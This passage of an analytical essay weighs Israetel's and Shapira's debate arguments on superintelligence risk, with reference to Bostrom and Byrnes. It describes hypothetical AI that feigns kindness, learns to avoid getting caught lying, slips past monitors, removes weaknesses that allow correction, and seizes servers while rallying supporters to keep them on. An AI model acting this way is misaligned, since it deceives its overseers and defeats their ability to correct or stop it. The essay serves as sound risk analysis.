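Israetel also said that a clever person with no concern for others would probably become the head of a large company rather than a killer, because killing people isn't very lucrative. That may be true in a society with police. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that was the best way to get digits, then destroy them once it expected to get more that way. For this reason, he warns against relying on this kind of self-interest to keep an AI safe.

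A very powerful AI might still have selfish reasons to behave well. Bostrom notes that it might be unsure whether other superintelligences exist, and might suspect that it is living in a simulation run by one. It could then treat weaker beings kindly in case something stronger was watching. This reasoning would fit the AI Israetel describes, which already worries about aliens, but the AI would have to guess what the observer wanted. Bostrom says only that such considerations could matter in ways nobody yet fully understands.

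People look after those who can't punish or repay them, including strangers' babies and injured animals. These feelings may have evolved because they were strategically useful, but people now care about babies and animals for their own sake. People also understand far more about morality than pigs do, yet they kill more than a billion pigs a year. How they treat an animal depends more on whether they care about it than on how well they understand it. A superintelligence would probably have to care about people too if it were to spare them once they were no longer useful. Israetel believes that companies are already building AI that cares about people.

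## Whether AI will start out good and its failures will be contained

Israetel cites the chatbots that companies already sell as evidence that they can build caring AI. In his second debate with Shapira, he said that no human is as compassionate as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. If ChatGPT were a person and someone punched it in the face, he said, it would answer that people have bad days. He thinks the companies have put the best of humanity into these systems and left out the worst, so a superintelligence built from them would start out as the kindest person who ever lived, even if it later took control of its own design.

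He compared this to making an unusually kind person king of the United States. Such a king could open concentration camps, but would be much less likely to than an average person, let alone Mao or Stalin. This is why he fears a superintelligence controlled by people more than one that controls itself, and would sooner trust the latter with nuclear weapons than Xi Jinping on a bad day.

Shapira partly agreed. He said he might prefer the latest Claude to an average person for moral decisions, but he doubted that the AI that ends up with real power will be much like Claude.

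Israetel also weakened his own evidence when he said that a superintelligence with motives badly at odds with ours "will fake it like it loves all of us until the very end." A good superintelligence and a treacherous one would then behave the same way, so no one could tell them apart by their kindness. Today's chatbots are probably worse at keeping up an act, so their kindness is better evidence of their own motives than of their successors' motives.

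Looking inside the systems doesn't yet settle the matter either, because both men agreed that researchers understand only a little of what goes on in these networks. Israetel said that people are black boxes too, which is true, but we have long experience of how people behave when they gain power and none of how a superintelligence would.

### Imitators and planners

Shapira expects an AI that can run a company or an army to have a "ruthless game-playing flavor". His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, sometimes with moves that made no sense to onlookers until it won. He thinks future AI will treat the world like that, choosing moves because they work, without any moral reasoning. He recommended an interview with Steven Byrnes for the full argument.

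In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) starts by asking how an AI could found a company and run it for years. Acting at random wouldn't work, so something must be finding the actions that do, and Byrnes knows of only two realistic candidates. One is imitation, in which a language model learns to predict what people would write and then writes it. Since most people aren't ruthless, a system that copies them won't be ruthless by default.

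The other is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, which means wanting certain results and searching for whatever actions produce them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, tends to produce this kind of AI. Byrnes thinks consequentialism turns harmless goals into dangerous ones. An AI that wants a person to be happy may find that forcibly drugging them works best, and an AI trained not to lie may instead learn not to get caught.

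Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce a superintelligence. Humans invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy, and an AI that goes far beyond human knowledge will have to do the same. He thinks either someone will make language models much more consequentialist, or a different kind of AI will replace them. He expects the second, but thinks either would be ruthless by default. He doesn't say this is unavoidable, since people also plan for results and their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. He hopes programmers will find something similar for AI, but says nobody knows how yet.

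The weakest part of this argument is the claim that today's language models get almost all their ability from imitation. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. If it also accounts for much of their ability, then a system can learn a good deal of planning and stay polite. The theorems that AI has proved in 2026 strengthen this objection, because nobody had written those proofs for it to copy. But mathematics, unlike running a company, offers few opportunities for ruthlessness, since an AI can't bribe or threaten a proof checker.

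A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* defended a position close to Israetel's. They thought it more than 50% likely that training an AI to have a good character would keep it nice while it learned to plan, though they were more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes replied that an AI that continues learning without people needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that this standard works as a goal. He argued that the longer the AI learns from that standard, the less its original human training matters, until it is no longer nice.

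The reply is especially troublesome for Israetel because he expects a superintelligence to learn continuously and redesign itself. He treats its good values as a head start, but Byrnes describes a process that would erode them. An AI might prevent this by choosing a standard that protected its values, as a person may avoid a job that would make them cruel. Nobody has run such a process long enough to find out, and 1% is a low figure for something this uncertain.

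### The goal engine

Shapira made a related argument about what he calls the goal engine, the part of an AI that finds ways to reach any objective. He compared an AI to a Porsche, which people buy for its engine and which can take them to a concert or a grocery store, wherever the driver chooses. He thinks most of what makes an AI powerful likewise has nothing to do with being good. Even a well-behaved superintelligence would need a very flexible goal engine to outwit enemies who might do anything, and someone who changed the AI's goals could use that engine for something terrible.

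Israetel answered that ChatGPT refuses to make him pornographic pictures and can explain its reasons, including the legal trouble OpenAI would face. He took this to mean that the guardrails were part of the system's understanding.

The joke helps Shapira's side, because one company's guardrails matter little if another company's system will do the job. Shapira added that anyone can download some models and remove their guardrails, much as a driver can disable a breathalyser without knowing how the engine works. That comparison is too simple, because training a language model to behave well changes the same network that does its planning and reasoning. It is an open question how easily someone could change the values of a very advanced system and leave its abilities intact.

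Shapira also asked what would happen if OpenAI accidentally flipped one negative sign. Suppose a company trains a medical AI with a score of +1 for curing a patient and −1 for poisoning one. With the sign flipped, the same training rewards poisoning. The AI would be just as intelligent, and its medical knowledge would make it better at poisoning patients.

Israetel said that a superintelligence would notice and ask, "Did you mean to do that?" He imagined a six-year-old girl in a shop bumping into the leg of a man in a bad mood. The man feels a flash of rage, wonders what is wrong with him, and doesn't hurt her. Shapira replied that a serial killer could stop to think in the same way and decide to carry on. The ordinary man stops because he already cares about not hurting children.

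Israetel almost conceded this. Speaking as the part of the AI that understands what people want, he said, "I don't have a dog in the fight, but that's not it." If that part has no stake in the outcome, it may recognise the mistake and do nothing, so some other part of the AI must be motivated to correct it.

A better answer would be that developers might train an AI to care about what they meant, so that it treated a bizarre instruction as a probable mistake and checked with them. It would then also want to correct errors in its other goals. This would be a real protection, but it would not help if the developers made their mistake in training the AI to care about what they meant. An AI that cared about the wrong version of what people meant might not report the problem.

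A completely reversed goal might also be one of the easier errors to catch. The medical AI would recommend poison in its first test, and the engineers would turn it off. A goal that is slightly wrong but produces good answers in every test is more dangerous, since people might not notice the error until they had given the system a lot of power.

### Easy to misdirect, hard to stop

Israetel also repeated his point that people could hack and stop any system with a weakness like the paperclip AI's. He argued that Shapira "can't have both" an AI that nobody can control and one that a single error can send off course.

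But he can have both at different times. Someone with access to a missile's controls can enter the wrong coordinates before launch and then be unable to call it back if it can't receive new instructions. An AI could likewise depend completely on its developers during training and be beyond their control a year later. Israetel himself said a superintelligence would engineer out its weaknesses. If its goal was wrong, those weaknesses would include anything people needed in order to correct it.

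On timing, Shapira said that no law of the universe guarantees another try. Israetel replied that the AI would have "permanent other tries", because it would keep learning and watching what it did. That again assumes that the AI wants what its makers wanted. If its goal were wrong, learning more would help it reach that goal.

He also trusts AI companies to build several layers of protection. An unsafe AI would bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so even companies racing each other have reason to be careful. He compared this to Tesla, which suffers whenever one of its self-driving cars crashes. But a car company can learn from each crash and improve the next version. The incentive works less well if nobody can undo the first serious AI failure.

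Shapira agreed that if people had a superintelligence they could trust, it should check the others, because it would do this better than people could. He wasn't confident that such checkers would exist everywhere in time. The first one is the hardest case, because people have to decide whether to trust it without help from another trustworthy superintelligence.

In *Live Q&A*, an April 2026 livestream, Shapira used an example from web security to explain why he expects monitoring to fail. A website may filter what visitors type to stop them from entering code that its pages would run, but hackers find strange combinations of characters that get past the filter. He thinks a superintelligence would similarly find gaps in a monitor, and that the more actions it took, the more chances it would have. He said monitoring might still gain a little time.

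Israetel pointed out that people had only recently found security flaws that had been in major companies' software for 25 years. This is a good reason to let AI do the checking, as he argued, but it is also a reason to doubt that the professionals he relies on will catch every problem in the first superintelligence.

### One rogue against many

Israetel doesn't think one failure would be enough to cause a disaster. He argues that if a single copy of Grok turned evil, it would have to fight every copy of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and all the other copies of Grok. He compared it to one bad person facing eight billion others. He sees no clear leader among the American companies, and since each is using AI to improve its AI, he expects them all to progress rapidly at the same time. He therefore thinks a singleton, one AI or group with lasting control over all its rivals, is very unlikely.

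How safe this is depends on how fast AI improves. Shapira said on the livestream that models anyone can download usually trail the best ones by about six months, and perhaps by as little as three. He thinks even three months could be decisive once AI is building better AI. Suppose, very roughly, that each company's AI doubles in ability at a steady rate. If it doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 19% better than its nearest rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times better. A rapid takeoff at every company would therefore widen the gap between them.

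Doubling every week is an extreme assumption, and shortages of chips and electricity would probably prevent it. Israetel also expects rivals to steal good ideas quickly. He said that intelligence "just leaks everywhere", and that no company could bomb another's data centres to stay ahead. But leaks can also help attackers. The AI newsletter thezvi reported in *AI #165* that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to Mythos, the model Israetel was counting on to defeat malicious software. Using a model is not the same as stealing it, and a company can cut users off, but the companies he calls the good guys won't always control who uses their best systems.

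The other superintelligences would also have to be willing to help. Companies train their models on much of the same human writing with similar methods, so a flaw that turned one against people might well exist in the others. Several AIs with bad values could also make a deal with the rogue instead of fighting it, and if the good ones did fight it, people would still have to survive the war.

Shapira told Israetel that "it only takes one" powerful system with bad steering. If there were 1,000 powerful systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of turning on people, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Israetel could accept this number and still be an optimist because he expects the other systems to stop it, but containment would then have to work nearly every time.

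### Hackers and persuaders

Israetel bases much of his confidence on the history of the internet. People once predicted that viruses would destroy it, and they were wrong. He says the staff at security companies are better paid and better educated than criminals, and he expects them to have better AI as well.

Shapira called this a very good point. But he thinks defenders have benefited because most of the best hackers chose to earn large salaries legally rather than risk prison. He expects that a criminal with a powerful AI won't need to recruit them. Israetel replied that the good side will still own most of the data centres, and therefore most of the intelligence. Shapira was willing to be slightly optimistic about defence on the internet itself.

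Shapira was more worried about an attack that gave the attacker the means to carry out the next one. The people who broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 could never have held it, because the army had time to regroup. But an AI that seized Google's and Amazon's computers would gain much of the power it needed to keep them. Israetel said people would unplug the servers. Shapira suggested that the AI might already have a popular movement demanding that the servers stay on.

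The AI could also get around computer security by phoning, paying or tricking people. Shapira imagined a thousand military pilots who all believed in the same social media leader, not knowing it was an AI. Israetel's solution is to give everybody an AI of their own. If a stranger in a car park asked for someone's bank details, that person's assistant would warn against sharing them. Bigger AIs run by governments and companies would look for manipulation on a large scale, and he expects them to win because they will have more computing power.

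This could work well against scams, but it is less reassuring if the assistant itself is the problem. Israetel wants people to take more and more of their decisions from AI, and he expects a superintelligence to be so persuasive and useful that nobody will turn against it. An AI in that position wouldn't need to approach people with a scam, because its users would already be asking it what to do, and many of them might be asking the same AI.

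Israetel admits that some small attacks will succeed in the next few years. But he considers it "insanely unlikely" that one of them will grow into permanent control of the world, because someone could stop it at so many points.

### Multiplying the stops

He uses the same reasoning for his near-zero P(doom), where three independent 1% chances of error would multiply to one in a million.

But Israetel's stops about good values and containment are no more independent than the others. He believes that AI will start out good, that it will correct its own errors, and that other AIs will contain any that go wrong. All three beliefs depend on training giving AI values that last as it becomes more intelligent, and Byrnes doubts that it will.

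Suppose there is a 1% chance that this shared assumption is false. If it is false, each stop fails half the time, and if it is true, each fails only 0.5% of the time. The chance that any particular stop fails is still about 1%:

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995

The chance that all three fail is very different:

0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.00125

That is one in 800, or 1,250 times the original answer. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the shared assumption is false, and extra stops that rely on the same assumption help much less than independent ones would. Ten independent stops would give a probability of one in 100 quintillion, compared with about one in 100,000 for ten that share the assumption. Israetel's final answer could therefore be far too low even if his 1% for each stop is exactly right.

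Giving the shared assumption only a 1% chance of being false is also generous to Israetel. If the chance is 10%, all three stops fail together about once in 80 cases.

His argument that an AI would spare people out of self-interest should help more than another fail-safe, because he means it to hold even for an AI with bad values. If it had only a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened to the other three, it would reduce the risk from one in 800 to one in 80,000. If it is as likely to fail as to hold, the risk falls only to one in 1,600.
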